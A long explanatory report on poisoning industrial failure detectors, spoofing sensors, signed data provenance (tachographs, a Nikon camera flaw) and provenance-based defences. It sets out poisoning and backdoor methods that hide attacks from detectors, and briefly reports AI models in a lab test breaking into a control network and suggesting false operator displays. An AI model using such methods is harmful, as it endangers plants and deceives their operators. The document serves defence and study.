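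The training procedure also changed. In 2020, the researchers added the poison to a block of older data ten times as long as the attack, and found that the poison they needed grew almost in proportion to the clean data. In 2021, they updated the trained network with the poison and only the latest part of the old data. Honest data may have had less influence in 2021, but the researchers did not test this difference separately.

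The 2020 conclusion was too confident, given how much depended on the choice of attacks. But the 2021 attacks also have a weakness, because they took place in a recording, which can't react to false readings. A real controller would open a valve or start a pump if a sensor showed a full tank as empty.

### A chemical plant that reacts

For the 2022 paper, the researchers used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a plant that makes two liquid products from four gases. It has 41 measurements and uses 20 controllers to keep the plant stable. The attacker falsified one sensor's readings for two or three hours to force a shutdown elsewhere in the plant.

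The controllers corrected small errors with no lasting effect, but large errors shut the plant down at once, which would expose the attacker. For errors in between, whether the same false reading caused a shutdown depended on when it began. In one test, poisoning also made the plant shut down more often and at lower attack strengths, so an attacker could accidentally stop the plant while still preparing.

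To cope with this, the researchers trained additional models to predict how the plant would respond. They list more than 19,000 simulated test cases for one attack. An attacker can't run thousands of trials on a real plant, and would need an accurate simulator of that plant.

With this preparation, between 4 and 11 poisoned stretches were enough for each attack. For three of the attacks, alarms fell from 276, 73 and 133 to zero, and for the fourth they fell from 349 to 71. Those 71 came after the false readings had ended and immediately before the shutdown, too late to help the operators. The experiment used only the stepwise method because the other method gave erratic results on these signals.

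The poisoning also worked on recordings from two other water systems, one of them simulated. For each system, one of the two methods failed with the longest window.

Kravchik and colleagues then used artificial signals to test an attacker who knows less. In all 70 combinations of settings, poison designed for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a different type of neural network, although it did reduce the error. An attacker who knew the type of network but not the exact training method did better. The paper gives success rates of 40% and 28% for two other training methods, but these seem too low. Its table lists 16 cases in which the original poisoning worked, and the same poison worked against the other two methods in 13 (81%) and 9 (56%) of them.

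### Making the detector harder to shift

The simplest defence is a lower threshold. In 2021, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the amount of poison an attack needed and made many attempts fail. On SWaT, the researchers could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms, so many of their successful attacks were against a detector whose threshold was four times as high as necessary. Other plants may have noisier data and be less able to lower the threshold.

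Longer windows also helped, because the false readings had to fit a longer history. The detector's F1 score on SWaT fell only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with windows of 10 to 40. But the 2022 experiments on artificial signals cast some doubt on this defence, because poison calculated for a window of 2 readings also worked on detectors with windows of 22, 32 and 42. The researchers added all of that poison at once, without first checking whether the detector would raise an alarm, so the test was easier than a real attack.

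The third proposal is to run two detectors with different window lengths and investigate when either raises an alarm. For one artificial attack, the researchers needed 8 poisoned stretches to deceive the short-window detector alone, 5 to deceive the long-window detector alone and 62 to deceive both together. Kravchik and colleagues repeated the 2021 results for all three defences in the 2022 paper, but did not test the defences on the chemical plant, where the results would have been more informative.

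The time this attack takes may be the best protection against it. In the experiments, the researchers retrained the detector after every poisoned stretch. If a plant retrained weekly, the 39 stretches that one SWaT attack needed with the longest window would take about nine months. During that time an engineer might replace the sensor, or ordinary drift might undo the poisoning. Retraining less often slows the attacker further, but it also leaves the plant with an older detector.

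A notarised archive can help a little here. The plant can keep a signed block of early data that nobody can alter unnoticed, train a second detector on it, and see whether that detector flags this month's readings. It will also flag changes caused by ordinary wear, so someone has to find the cause, for example by lowering a measuring tape into a tank.

### Four ways to corrupt a source

Kravchik and colleagues write that an attacker can falsify a sensor's readings by replacing the sensor, reprogramming it, influencing it from outside, or sending false data over its link to the controller. The experiments changed numbers in recordings and in a simulator, so they don't show how difficult any of these attacks would be in practice. The table compares signing at a gateway with signing inside the sensor, assuming the gateway sits behind the controller.

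| What the attacker does | Would signing at the gateway expose it? | Would signing inside the sensor expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the sensor | No | Yes, if the plant accepts only the original sensor's key |
| Reprograms the sensor or changes its calibration | No | Only if the chip signs the measurement before the altered software processes it |
| Influences the sensor from outside | No | No |
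| Sends false data over the cable or wireless link | No | Yes, because the attacker doesn't have the key |

A gateway signature fails in every row because the reading is already false when the gateway receives it. It still preserves the false readings and their dates, which would help investigators work out how long the attacker had been shifting the detector.

Signing inside the sensor is much better, but an attacker who replaces the sensor will still pass the check if they can register the new device's key, as with a replaced gateway. If someone swapped the sensor before installation, the plant will have registered the wrong key from the start.

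Whether a signature helps expose a reprogrammed sensor depends on what it covers. The prototype chip described earlier hashes its raw measurement, so an auditor could recalculate the temperature and notice that someone had changed the conversion. A sensor that signs only the calculated temperature would sign the false value. An attacker with access to the cable can still resend an old signed reading unless the receiving computer checks the sequence numbers.

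The attacker could also move the genuine sensor without altering it. A level sensor unbolted from a tank and mounted over a bucket would sign readings of the bucket's level with the right key and at the right time.

Kravchik and colleagues point out that installing a second sensor, the obvious remedy, protects better against faults than against sabotage. The two sensors often share a location, a lock and a supplier, so anyone who can reach one can probably reach the other.

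### Sound, magnets and radio waves

Some interference needs no access to the sensor's software or wiring. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) survey attacks on the step in which a sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. They write that this step "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". A digital signature cannot cover it because signatures are computed on bits, and the signal has not yet been digitised.

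A vibration sensor may contain a tiny weight on springs. Sound at a suitable pitch can move the weight even when the machine is still, and the sensor then reports vibration. Some sensors measure electric current through the magnetic field around a wire, so a nearby magnet adds to the reading. A cable can pick up radio waves like an aerial, and the electronics behind it may turn the rapid oscillation into a small steady voltage. In a thermometer, that voltage looks like a change in temperature.

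The damage to a model that learns from these signals would depend on how well the attacker can control the sensor's readings. Making a sensor behave erratically is easier than moving its reading smoothly in a chosen direction for months, as the retraining attack requires. But crude interference might be enough to spoil the training data or to create a recognisable pattern that serves as a backdoor's trigger.

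Metal shielding, filters and better cables reduce interference. Some sensors have two sensing elements that respond differently to the real signal but alike to interference, and the electronics subtract one reading from the other to cancel the interference. For a sensor that feeds an important model, these ordinary engineering measures are probably more useful than a better signature.

### Testing a sensor with random signals

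Another approach tests whether a sensor responds to its surroundings. PyCRA does this for active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. For instance, a radar gauge above a tank sends radio waves down to the liquid and uses the echo to work out the level. An attacker with a transmitter could send a false echo.

PyCRA briefly switches off the sensor's own transmitter at random moments. No echo should come back during that time, so any signal the receiver picks up must come from another source. The attacker doesn't know when the transmitter will switch off, and so keeps transmitting after it has.

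The random timing is the only secret, and an attacker who watches the sensor's transmitter can see when it stops. *Sampling Race* describes how to defeat checks of this kind. According to a summary of the paper, the sensor takes readings at intervals and its electronics add a delay, so the check finds nothing wrong if the attacker's equipment can detect the silence and stop transmitting before the sensor would notice the false echo. A plant that relies on PyCRA would therefore need sensors that react faster than an attacker's equipment for as long as the sensors remain in use.

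PyCRA also doesn't work for the pump's thermometer, which sends nothing into its surroundings. For such sensors, the plant can test the process instead. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proposes that equipment that acts on the plant, such as pumps and valves, add small, secret random variations to its actions. If a controller varies a pump's speed slightly, the flow should vary with it. A sensor that reports invented or old values will not show the right variations, because the attacker doesn't know them.

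This could expose a replaced sensor, a reprogrammed one or false data on the cable, including many cases that a gateway signature misses. It is less clear how well this would detect the gradual attack. A sensor that measures the true flow and reports it 2% too high would still show the variations, so the plant would have to predict their size very accurately to notice the error. The variations also have to be large enough to measure but too small to harm the product.

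Random tests and notarisation could be used together. If the plant adds the random signal to its signed log after using it, an auditor can check years later whether the readings responded as they should have. This check would provide evidence about the physical process as well as the file, though it would not prove that every value was right.

### An object on a metal plate

*SHM*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes an attack that needs no false sensor once the model is in use. Structural health monitoring (SHM) uses sensors attached to a bridge, rail or pipe to detect damage. The team fitted a metal plate with piezoelectric sensors, which convert vibration to voltage and back, and trained a neural network to estimate the position and size of defects from waves travelling through the plate.

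The network contained a backdoor triggered by an object placed on the plate. When the object was present, the network could miss a real defect or treat a critical one as harmless; otherwise it behaved normally. The attack succeeded in more than 80% of the physical trials and more than 90% of the digital ones. The gap is understandable, because a physical object and a defect both disturb the waves, and their effects interact in ways that are hard to reproduce digitally.

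CEA-List calls this the first experimental demonstration of its kind. The claim is plausible for structural monitoring, but earlier research had already used physical triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reported face-recognition models that made mistakes when a person wore or held a particular object.

The plate results are difficult to judge in detail. The team presented early results at a workshop in Paris in September 2025 and planned to submit a paper to a major conference. The institute's account omits the number of trials, the type of object and the share of the training data that the team poisoned. The institute explains only that the team linked the trigger to a wrong answer during training, not how they did so, so it is unclear what notarisation would have shown.

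If the team added the trigger's pattern to stored recordings, signatures made at capture would no longer have matched, and a plant that checked them would have rejected the files. A signed label file would also fail the check if someone changed the defect sizes in it.

Signatures would not catch the poisoning if someone put the object on the plate while recording the training data. The sensors would have captured real waves from a plate with an object on it, so every signature would be valid. The person recording the data could then sign a false label, such as "no defect" for a cracked plate, and only a new inspection would reveal the error. The 2020 face-recognition experiments worked without digital manipulation of the trigger, so a camera that signed its pictures would have signed the poisoned ones too.

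The attacker might not need false labels. If most recordings with the object come from undamaged plates, the network may learn to associate the object with an undamaged plate even though every "no defect" label is correct. CEA-List does not report testing this. A plant could check for it by recording the conditions of each measurement, including anything attached to the structure, and looking for any condition that always comes with the same label.

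Staging the data takes effort, however. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports success with 10% of the data poisoned. If a monitoring team made 2,000 training recordings, an attacker would have to be present with the object for 200 of them. An employee who collects the data could easily do that, but an outsider probably couldn't.

Once the model is in use, signatures don't help. The *BadTime* attack on forecasting models needs its trigger in the live readings, so the attacker has to tamper with sensors or data. With the structural monitor, the attacker only has to put something on the structure. A camera or a guard might notice it. An inspector might too, if the plant still inspects places where the model has found nothing wrong.

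### How likely are such attacks?

Breaking into a plant's network may be getting easier. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models in an isolated laboratory that resembled a factory. According to Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an October 2026 opinion article about the tests, the models completed all eight objectives. In one scenario, a model got from a compromised outer defence to taking actions inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a robotic arm and moved it within minutes.

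People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, and Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment. The tests therefore show how quickly AI can do the technical work of an intrusion, but not that it would succeed unaided in a defended plant. The article does not name the models.

A model found a gateway that already had authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices. If such a gateway also signs readings for notarisation, an intruder there could probably get false ones signed. The model's output also included ideas for making operators' screens show false information, but the article does not report that anyone was deceived.

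None of the objectives described in the article involved training data. Poisoning a detector would take much longer than breaking into the system, since the intruder would have to stay unnoticed through several rounds of retraining. AI might shorten the modelling that made the chemical-plant attack laborious, but these tests don't show whether it would.

Kravchik and colleagues compare their chemical-plant attacks with Stuxnet, the malware that targeted nuclear centrifuges in Iran. Stuxnet was a real case of stealthy industrial sabotage, which makes a patient, well-informed attacker believable. But it attacked the machines themselves, so it isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned a plant's training data.

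For most plants, gradual poisoning through a sensor is probably a remote threat. Someone who can falsify a tank's level readings for months can usually cause damage sooner and more easily by other means, unless a good detector would catch them. A dishonest employee who stages or mislabels a few hundred training recordings seems a more realistic worry, because that requires no malware, simulator or knowledge of the model's internal numbers.

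## Signed but false records: the digital tachograph and a Nikon camera

Two products sold with source authentication give some idea of how reliable signed data is when many people have a reason to falsify it, which experiments can't show. The digital tachograph records how long lorry and coach drivers in Europe drive and rest, and the Nikon Z6III is a camera that could sign its own photographs. Both have produced false records with valid signatures, though neither case involved poisoning an AI model.

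### How a tachograph protects its records

EU rules normally allow a lorry driver nine hours at the wheel a day, with a 45-minute break after at most four and a half hours, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency* (2011) put staff at 30 to 40% of a haulier's operating costs, so a company that breaks these limits can undercut its competitors.

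New lorries have needed a digital tachograph since May 2006. A motion sensor on the gearbox sends electrical pulses along a cable as the gears turn. The vehicle unit in the cab converts the pulses to speed and distance and stores them with the time and the driver's identity, which it reads from a personal smart card.

The vehicle unit works only with a sensor that an approved workshop has paired with it. To pair them, the workshop inserts a card that holds half of a master key. The vehicle unit holds the other half. With the complete key, the unit decrypts the sensor's individual key and uses that key to send the sensor a new secret for their later messages. A substitute sensor, or a device spliced into the cable, doesn't have this secret, so the unit should record an error.

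The records also carry signatures. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) defines downloading as copying the stored data "together with the digital signature", so an inspector can check whether anyone has changed the file since the download. Few factories protect their data this well between sensor and archive.

### A driver recorded as resting at the wheel

The pairing can't protect the gap between the turning gear and the sensor. The sensor detects the gear's movement across this gap as a physical effect, which a magnet can disturb. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen argue that nobody can authenticate this step. If a magnet disturbs it, the sensor sends a report of no movement over its properly encrypted link, and the vehicle unit stores and signs a period of rest.

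Spanish officers found such a case near Santiago de Compostela, as Trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving* reports. They had just watched a lorry drive past, but its tachograph showed the driver resting. An authorised centre tested the tachograph with the magnet in place and got the same false record. Once the magnet was removed, it worked normally.

In November 2026, Spanish police arrested two drivers over a different method, described in The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026). Someone had changed the tachograph's settings. The lorry had reached 96.7 km/h, above its limit of 90, but the records initially showed no speeding. If a sensor sends 8,000 pulses per kilometre but the vehicle unit is set to 8,600, the unit records 96.7 km/h as just under 90. Changing the range of the pump's temperature transmitter works the same way.

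In both cases the evidence came from outside the signed record. The first set of officers had seen the lorry moving, and the second compared the settings with those from the last official check. In Hungary, customs officers searched an overweight lorry and found an added cable with a switch, according to *Nem akármit találtak a NAV-osok egy kamionban* (Vezess, 2026). On a test lap of the car park with the driver, the speed display showed the true speed while the tachograph recorded rest.

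A working sensor can also produce false records. Police organisations told the European Commission that misuse of driver cards accounted for about 40% of tachograph fraud. If one driver borrows another's card, the tachograph records the journey correctly but under the wrong name. A factory has the same problem when technicians share a login for signing labels.

### Magnets, seals and a second source of motion data

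In 2007, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reported on attacks against the tachograph. The 2009 regulation cites that work and adds several defences, which later rules extended.

| Applied from | Requirement | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Workshops look for manipulation devices and, after a suspicious event, compare the fitted sensor with the paired one | A dishonest workshop can ignore what it finds |
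| October 2012 | New motion sensors resist magnetic fields or cause the unit to record a fault | Older sensors stay in use |
| October 2012 | A second, independent source corroborates the motion sensor | The compulsory alarm covers only a reported speed of zero |
| June 2019 | New vehicles have a smart tachograph, which uses satellite positioning as a second source | Older vehicles don't have it |
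| August 2024 | Roadside officers have equipment to read warning data by radio from a distance | Officers still have to stop the lorry and find the cause |

The second source is the most useful idea here for a factory, because it tests whether a reading is true. The 2009 rules require an alarm, called a "Vehicle Motion Conflict", when the sensor shows zero speed but another source shows movement continuously for more than one minute. This should catch a lorry that is recorded as stationary while it drives along a motorway, but not one whose settings make every speed 7% too low. The rules also let manufacturers add a comparison of speeds, which would catch a 7% error if its tolerance were small enough.

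The alarm doesn't correct the record. The vehicle unit saves the longest conflict for each of the last ten days on which one occurred and the five longest from the past year. It doesn't copy them to the driver's card, so an inspector who reads only the card will miss them. A plant that installs a second sensor should store any disagreement beside the readings, where the training script can access it.

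Workshops seal the sensor to the gearbox so that an inspector can see whether anyone has removed it, but the seals were a weak point. According to the European Commission's summary, a 2010 study by the Joint Research Centre found that seals had no common minimum standard and that some were fragile and easy to forge. Fake seals were available online. Some operators also sealed parts that didn't need it, to avoid fines from officers who didn't know the rules, and these unnecessary seals made real tampering harder to spot. The 2009 regulation required workshops to report broken seals and keep the reports for at least two years.

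Motion sensors also need a security certificate before they can go on sale, and the Joint Research Centre's *Digital Tachograph* (2017) sets out the requirements. Certification should keep badly designed sensors off the market, but it can't stop someone from tampering with a certified sensor later.

Replacing the old equipment has taken many years. The 2009 regulation didn't require anyone to replace a working digital tachograph. Lorries on international routes have since had to change to the newest version, most of them by August 2025, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) lets first-generation units stay in domestic use until they wear out. A factory that buys better sensors can likewise expect to train models on data from the old ones for a long time.

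### Did manipulation fall?

The published figures give no reliable measure of tachograph fraud. The 2011 assessment had no historical data on fraud. It reported about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks during 2007 and 2008. Police organisations informally estimated that magnets and similar devices accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences, which would be roughly 90,000 cases, or one check in a hundred.

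British figures are much lower. OPTAC's *BBC*, a software vendor's summary of a BBC report, gives more than 440 lorries with manipulated tachographs in 223,000 checks between April 2016 and March 2017, or about one in 500. The British agency suspected another 400 drivers but couldn't prove it. According to Layfield (2017), in *Importing Tachograph Fraud*, the number of drivers caught had risen 21% in a year, which could mean more cheating or better inspections. The two sets of figures cover different countries and count different things, so they don't show a fall since 2008.

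More recently, offences involving recording equipment in the EU rose from 9% of all offences in 2019–2020 to 12% in 2021–2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Total offences also rose, from 2.25 million to 3.03 million, so equipment offences increased from about 200,000 to about 360,000. But this category includes broken tachographs as well as misused and manipulated ones. Inspectors also visited 44% more companies, where they find more offences per day of records than at the roadside. Meanwhile, the number of officers trained to analyse digital records fell from about 20,000 to 17,000.

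Better figures will come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026), whose reporting form lists malfunction separately from "misuse or manipulation". The form first covers 2027 and 2028, and national reports on those years are due in September 2029. Countries may still report the use of a borrowed card and tampering with a magnet on the same line.

The new sensors have probably made the simplest magnets less effective, but some drivers still use magnets. Alpha TV's *Ελευσίνα* reports that Greek police arrested a driver in November 2026 over a magnet that also disabled the lorry's speed limiter. The report mentions tachograph sheets, so this may have been an old device that writes on paper. The reports of the Spanish and Hungarian cases don't give the tachograph's generation either, so it's unclear whether the second source of motion data failed.

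These rates are not a forecast for factories. A haulier owns the tachograph, has daily access to it and makes money from false records, while most plant operators want to know the real temperature of their bearings. The comparison is closer when a company sells its data or uses it to show that it has met a contract or an emissions limit.

### A camera that signed a picture it hadn't taken

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera attach a signed record of origin to each photograph. The record follows the C2PA standard, whose guidance on machine learning recommends similar records for training data. According to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, part of the camera's manual, once the user loads a digital certificate, the camera can record details such as the camera used, the time and the photographer "in a format that is difficult to tamper with".

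The photographer Adam Horshack found a way round this within days. The camera can overlay several exposures and lets the user choose an existing file as the first. According to Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary*, it didn't check whether that file was authentic. Horshack supplied a picture from a camera without the signing function, and the Z6III signed the result as its own. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that he didn't have to break the cryptography.

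Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, so Horshack didn't need to photograph a screen.

Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Its public notice, which Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces, didn't describe the fault. The suspension stopped users from loading new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service. Later that month, Nikon told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued.

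The service doesn't seem to have returned by spring 2026. Nikon promised to announce a restart, but at the end of March 2026 Nikon Rumors' page of articles about the flaw listed only the September notices. This is weak evidence, because the site could have filed news of a restart elsewhere.

### A deceived sensor and a faulty signer

The magnet caused the tachograph to record rest falsely, although its keys and signing worked as designed. Only the tampered lorry's records are affected. Withdrawing its key would not help, because the tachograph would sign the same false records with a new one.

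The Z6III's software signed data that hadn't come from the light sensor, so nobody had to feed the sensor false input. Any camera with that software and a certificate could do the same. The manufacturer can fix this kind of fault with an update, but until then it affects honest and dishonest owners alike.

A factory gateway could easily have the same fault as the camera. If the gateway can import readings that a controller stored during a network failure, and signs them exactly as it signs live ones, anyone who can prepare an import file can get invented data signed. The gateway should mark imported readings as imported, and the plant should test whether it does. The prototype chip from Cardes and colleagues avoids the problem in hardware.

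A second, independent sensor could expose both kinds of false record, which is a good reason to buy a few extra thermometers before paying for stronger signatures.

### What revocation does to honest records

An issuer revokes a certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it any more. This works only if the people checking signatures look for the notice. PetaPixel reports that the available C2PA tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, the fake pictures failed. Other checking sites went on accepting them, according to heise online's *Photo news*. A training script can miss revocations in the same way. It should fetch the current list of revoked certificates before every run, even for data that passed last month, and stop if it can't get the list.

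Revocation also affects photographers who did nothing wrong. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on their existing pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". A photographer who took an honest picture on 1 September lost that proof too, because nothing in the signature distinguishes the picture from the flying pug. The photographer now needs other evidence that the picture is genuine, such as the neighbouring frames or a witness.

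Trusted timestamps, which help after a key theft, wouldn't have shown which Nikon pictures to trust, because the fault existed from the first day of the service and no credentials predated it. If each credential had reliably stated whether the camera had combined several exposures, checkers might have rejected only the combined pictures.

Nikon could switch its service off because photographers had managed without it before, but regulators can't do that with tachographs. The 2009 regulation covers the case where the tachograph's security becomes too outdated for new equipment to get a certificate. If no lawful alternative exists, countries keep approving the equipment anyway, and the Commission has a year to start restoring the original level of security. A factory whose pumps depend on the affected sensors is in much the same position, and will keep the pumps running even though the sensors'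 signatures prove little.

### When the revoked sensor has already trained a model

Suppose a plant has 1,000 sensors and 200 of them are the same model. After 14 months, the manufacturer announces that these sensors can sign data they didn't measure, and revokes their certificates. If every sensor in the plant takes one reading a second, those 200 have produced about 7.3 billion readings, a fifth of the plant's data. The plant has retrained its failure detector every month, so up to 14 versions may have been trained on those readings.

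Revoking a certificate does not change a model that has already been trained. The influence of the readings can't simply be subtracted from the model, so the plant has to train a new version. The plant can use signed batch records to identify which versions of the model used the data, if each reading also identifies the sensor's model and software version. Otherwise, it may have to treat every version as suspect.

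The plant then has to decide whether to discard the readings. After the revocation, the signatures no longer prove anything, but most of the readings are probably still true. Discarding them all could do more harm than an attacker would. If the 200 sensors are on the oldest pumps, they may have recorded 22 of the plant's 30 bearing failures, and a detector trained on the remaining eight would be much worse at detecting them.

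A better approach is to keep only the readings that agree with an independent sensor of another make, or with the motor's power consumption. The plant can also train one version of the model with the disputed data and one without, then compare them on a test set that engineers have checked by hand. A large difference deserves investigation, but similar scores don't rule out a backdoor. For a model that controls a safety function, the plant should use only readings with independent support, and rely on a fixed temperature alarm until it has enough of them.

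Knowing what the fault was would greatly help the plant decide which readings to keep. If the fault affected only imported readings, for instance, the plant could check the periods after network failures and keep the rest. Nikon's notices gave customers no such detail, and customers learned it from Horshack and the photography press. A factory can't count on an outsider to explain the fault, so its purchase contract should require the supplier to disclose how a fault works and which software versions have it. The factory should also buy its second sensors from a different manufacturer, so that one revocation doesn't remove both sources of evidence.

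## Using records of origin to find poisoned sources

When a manufacturer revokes a sensor's certificates, the plant knows which readings to doubt. More often, a plant would suspect that some of its data is false without knowing where the false data came from. A trustworthy record of origin still helps, because it links each reading to a device, site, supplier, software version and time. An attacker can usually reach only some devices or sites, so false readings tend to share an origin, and the plant can test all the data from one origin together.

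*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018), a paper by IBM researchers, describes a hypothetical regulator that puts sensors around factories and trains a model on how emissions affect air quality. A factory manager releases a harmful chemical beside the sensors whenever the air is likely to be clean, so that the model learns to treat the chemical as harmless. The sensors measure the chemical correctly, and every signature is valid. But the manager can do this at only one factory, and the signatures show which readings came from there.

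### Training with and without each source

The same group had introduced its method a year earlier in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017). They divide the training data by one recorded feature, such as the device it came from. They train one model on all the data and another on everything except one device's data, then compare the two models on a set of trusted examples. If the model trained without that device's data does better, they remove the data permanently and test the next device.

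Suppose a plant has ten pumps, each with a vibration sensor, and its engineers want a model that tells failing pumps from healthy ones. For simplicity, the model is a single alarm threshold, halfway between the average healthy and failing readings. Eight sensors average 2 millimetres a second when their pump is healthy and 6 when it is failing. Sensor 4 is on an old pump that shakes more, so its averages are 4 and 8. Someone has fixed a small motor beside sensor 7 and runs it only while the pump is healthy, so sensor 7 averages 12 when the pump is healthy and 6 when it is failing.

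Engineers have recorded a trusted test set on ordinary pumps, half of them healthy and half failing. Its readings follow bell curves centred on 2 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Training data | Alarm threshold (mm/s) | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sensors | 4.70 | 95.0% |
| Without one of the eight ordinary sensors | 4.78 | 94.3% |
| Without sensor 4 | 4.56 | 96.0% |
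| Without sensor 7 | 4.22 | 97.5% |

Removing sensor 7 helps most, and it also cuts the share of failures the model misses from 9.7% to 3.8%. But removing sensor 4 helps too, and the 2017 method would discard sensor 4's data even though every reading is true.

The 2018 version reduces this risk with a calibration step, which measures how much accuracy changes when the plant adds or removes data known to be good. The researchers ran 20 such trials and flagged a device only if removing it improved accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. In the pump example, a threshold of 1.5 percentage points would flag sensor 7 but not sensor 4. However, this rule sets the threshold low enough that, if the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of devices with good data will exceed it by chance, or about 160 in a plant with 1,000 such devices.

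A plant that size would also have to train about 1,000 extra models, and one sensor in 1,000 may make no visible difference. For such cases, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest picking 10 to 20 devices at random, training on their data with and without the suspect device's data, and repeating this several times. An older defence called RONI would require many more than 1,000 models because it tests every training example separately.

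### When no data is trusted

If the plant has no trusted examples, it can split each device's data at random, using half for training and half for testing. When it tests a device, it leaves that device's data out of both halves.

In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, one device supplied false labels. Removing the device's data from training alone lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test data still contained its false labels and the better model's predictions were marked wrong against them. Removing the device's data from the test set as well, which requires a record of where each example came from, raised accuracy from 82% to 93%.

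### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the 2017 method with simulated devices and two published attacks on support vector machines, which classify data by drawing a boundary between classes. One set of tests used artificial data with two classes. With ten honest devices, two compromised ones and 200 poisoned examples, the attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by about 20 points. The method needed at least 120 trusted examples to be better than no defence, and its detection was nearly perfect with 280. In the other tests, which used handwritten fours and zeros, 90 trusted examples were enough to help a lot.

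The results depended heavily on how many devices the attacker controlled. With 50 examples from each device and 30% of the devices compromised, the undefended model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The method raised this to 73%, compared with 93% for a model trained only on clean data. With 10% compromised, however, RONI raised accuracy from 85.8% to 89.0%, while the method lowered it to 83.4%, probably because it discarded data from uncompromised devices.

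With 100 examples per device, the 2017 method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised. The calibrated version still improved the model when 70% were compromised, but it used 300 trusted examples for 1,000 training examples, far more than most plants could check by hand. The version without trusted data stopped helping when 25% of the data was poisoned. According to the 2018 paper's discussion of related work, this version still helps at that level, which contradicts the paper's results.

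Compromised devices were easier to find in these tests than they would be in a real plant, because they sent only poisoned data. A sensor that sends correct readings 99% of the time would be much harder to find, and the plant would lose more good data by removing it.

Later theory supports keeping sources separate. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that a suitable method can get as close as desired to the best possible model if attackers control fewer than half of the sources and each source supplies enough data. Merging the sources before applying a robust training method cannot achieve this. Adding more sources may not help if each supplies little data. The proof assumes that all honest sources measure the same kind of thing in the same conditions, which isn't true of the old pump. *Robust Learning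 from Untrusted Sources* (2019) reports success even with more than half of the data corrupted, but its method needs a small clean data set for reference.

The groups can also be periods of time. *Temporal Robustness Against Data Poisoning* uses the date of each example to limit the damage from an attack that lasts only a limited time, however many examples the attacker poisons. An attacker who could change the dates would defeat this defence, so trusted timestamps would be useful here.

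The freely available Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes both versions of the method in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module. The default threshold seems to be an accuracy change of 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which would easily miss sensor 7, so a plant should set its own.

### When the comparison misleads

Two compromised devices can keep each other from being detected if the plant has no trusted data. In a simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, examples above zero mostly belonged to one class and those below zero to the other. Device A supplied false examples at 5 and device B supplied some at 2.5, which together moved the model's boundary to 4.54. When the researchers left out device A's data, the boundary moved back towards zero, and the model's output no longer matched the labels on device B's false examples in the test data. Measured accuracy therefore fell from 89% to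 78%, which made device A's data appear legitimate.

Device B can also place its examples so that an honest device looks harmful, which a saboteur could use to make the plant throw away its best data. To counter this, the researchers recheck all the other devices whenever they find a bad one. For 1,000 sensors, that could take up to a million comparisons instead of 1,000. If devices A and B are at the same site, testing the whole site as one group would take far fewer comparisons.

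Trusted test data can also fail by not containing the condition the attacker is targeting. Suppose the motor beside sensor 7 runs only during cold starts, and the model treats cold starts separately. A test set recorded in summer on warm pumps would give the same score with and without the sensor. As with Dahme's trucks, the plant should compare scores for each type of fault and each operating condition as well as overall accuracy, though it still can't test for a condition nobody has thought of.

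Removing sources to raise test accuracy can increase false alarms on an honest but unusual source, such as the old pump. After removing sensor 7, the plant could raise its test accuracy from 97.5% to 97.7% by also removing sensor 4. But the alarm threshold would fall to 4.0, and the share of the old pump's healthy readings that set off a false alarm would rise from 41% to 50%. Test accuracy doesn't reflect this increase because the test set contains only ordinary pumps. The old pump needs its own threshold.

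Removing suspicious data often has this side effect. Baracaldo et al., in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, found that many of the defences they tested increased resistance to poisoning but made the treatment of some groups in the data less fair. Before discarding a source, an engineer should visit the machine to look for a physical cause of the suspicious data, since a motor fixed beside a sensor or a worn-out pump is easy to see.

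### Checking readings against physics and neighbours

Some false readings contradict other measurements, and finding them requires no model training. For a tank with straight sides:

```
expected rise in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area of the tank's base
```

If a tank with a base of 2 square metres takes in 3.0 cubic metres an hour and lets out 2.4, its level should rise by 50 millimetres in ten minutes. If the level sensor shows a rise of only 20 millimetres, the sensor or one of the flow meters is wrong, or the tank is leaking. The check doesn't show which of these is the cause, but to pass it an attacker has to falsify at least two instruments consistently or keep the false values small.

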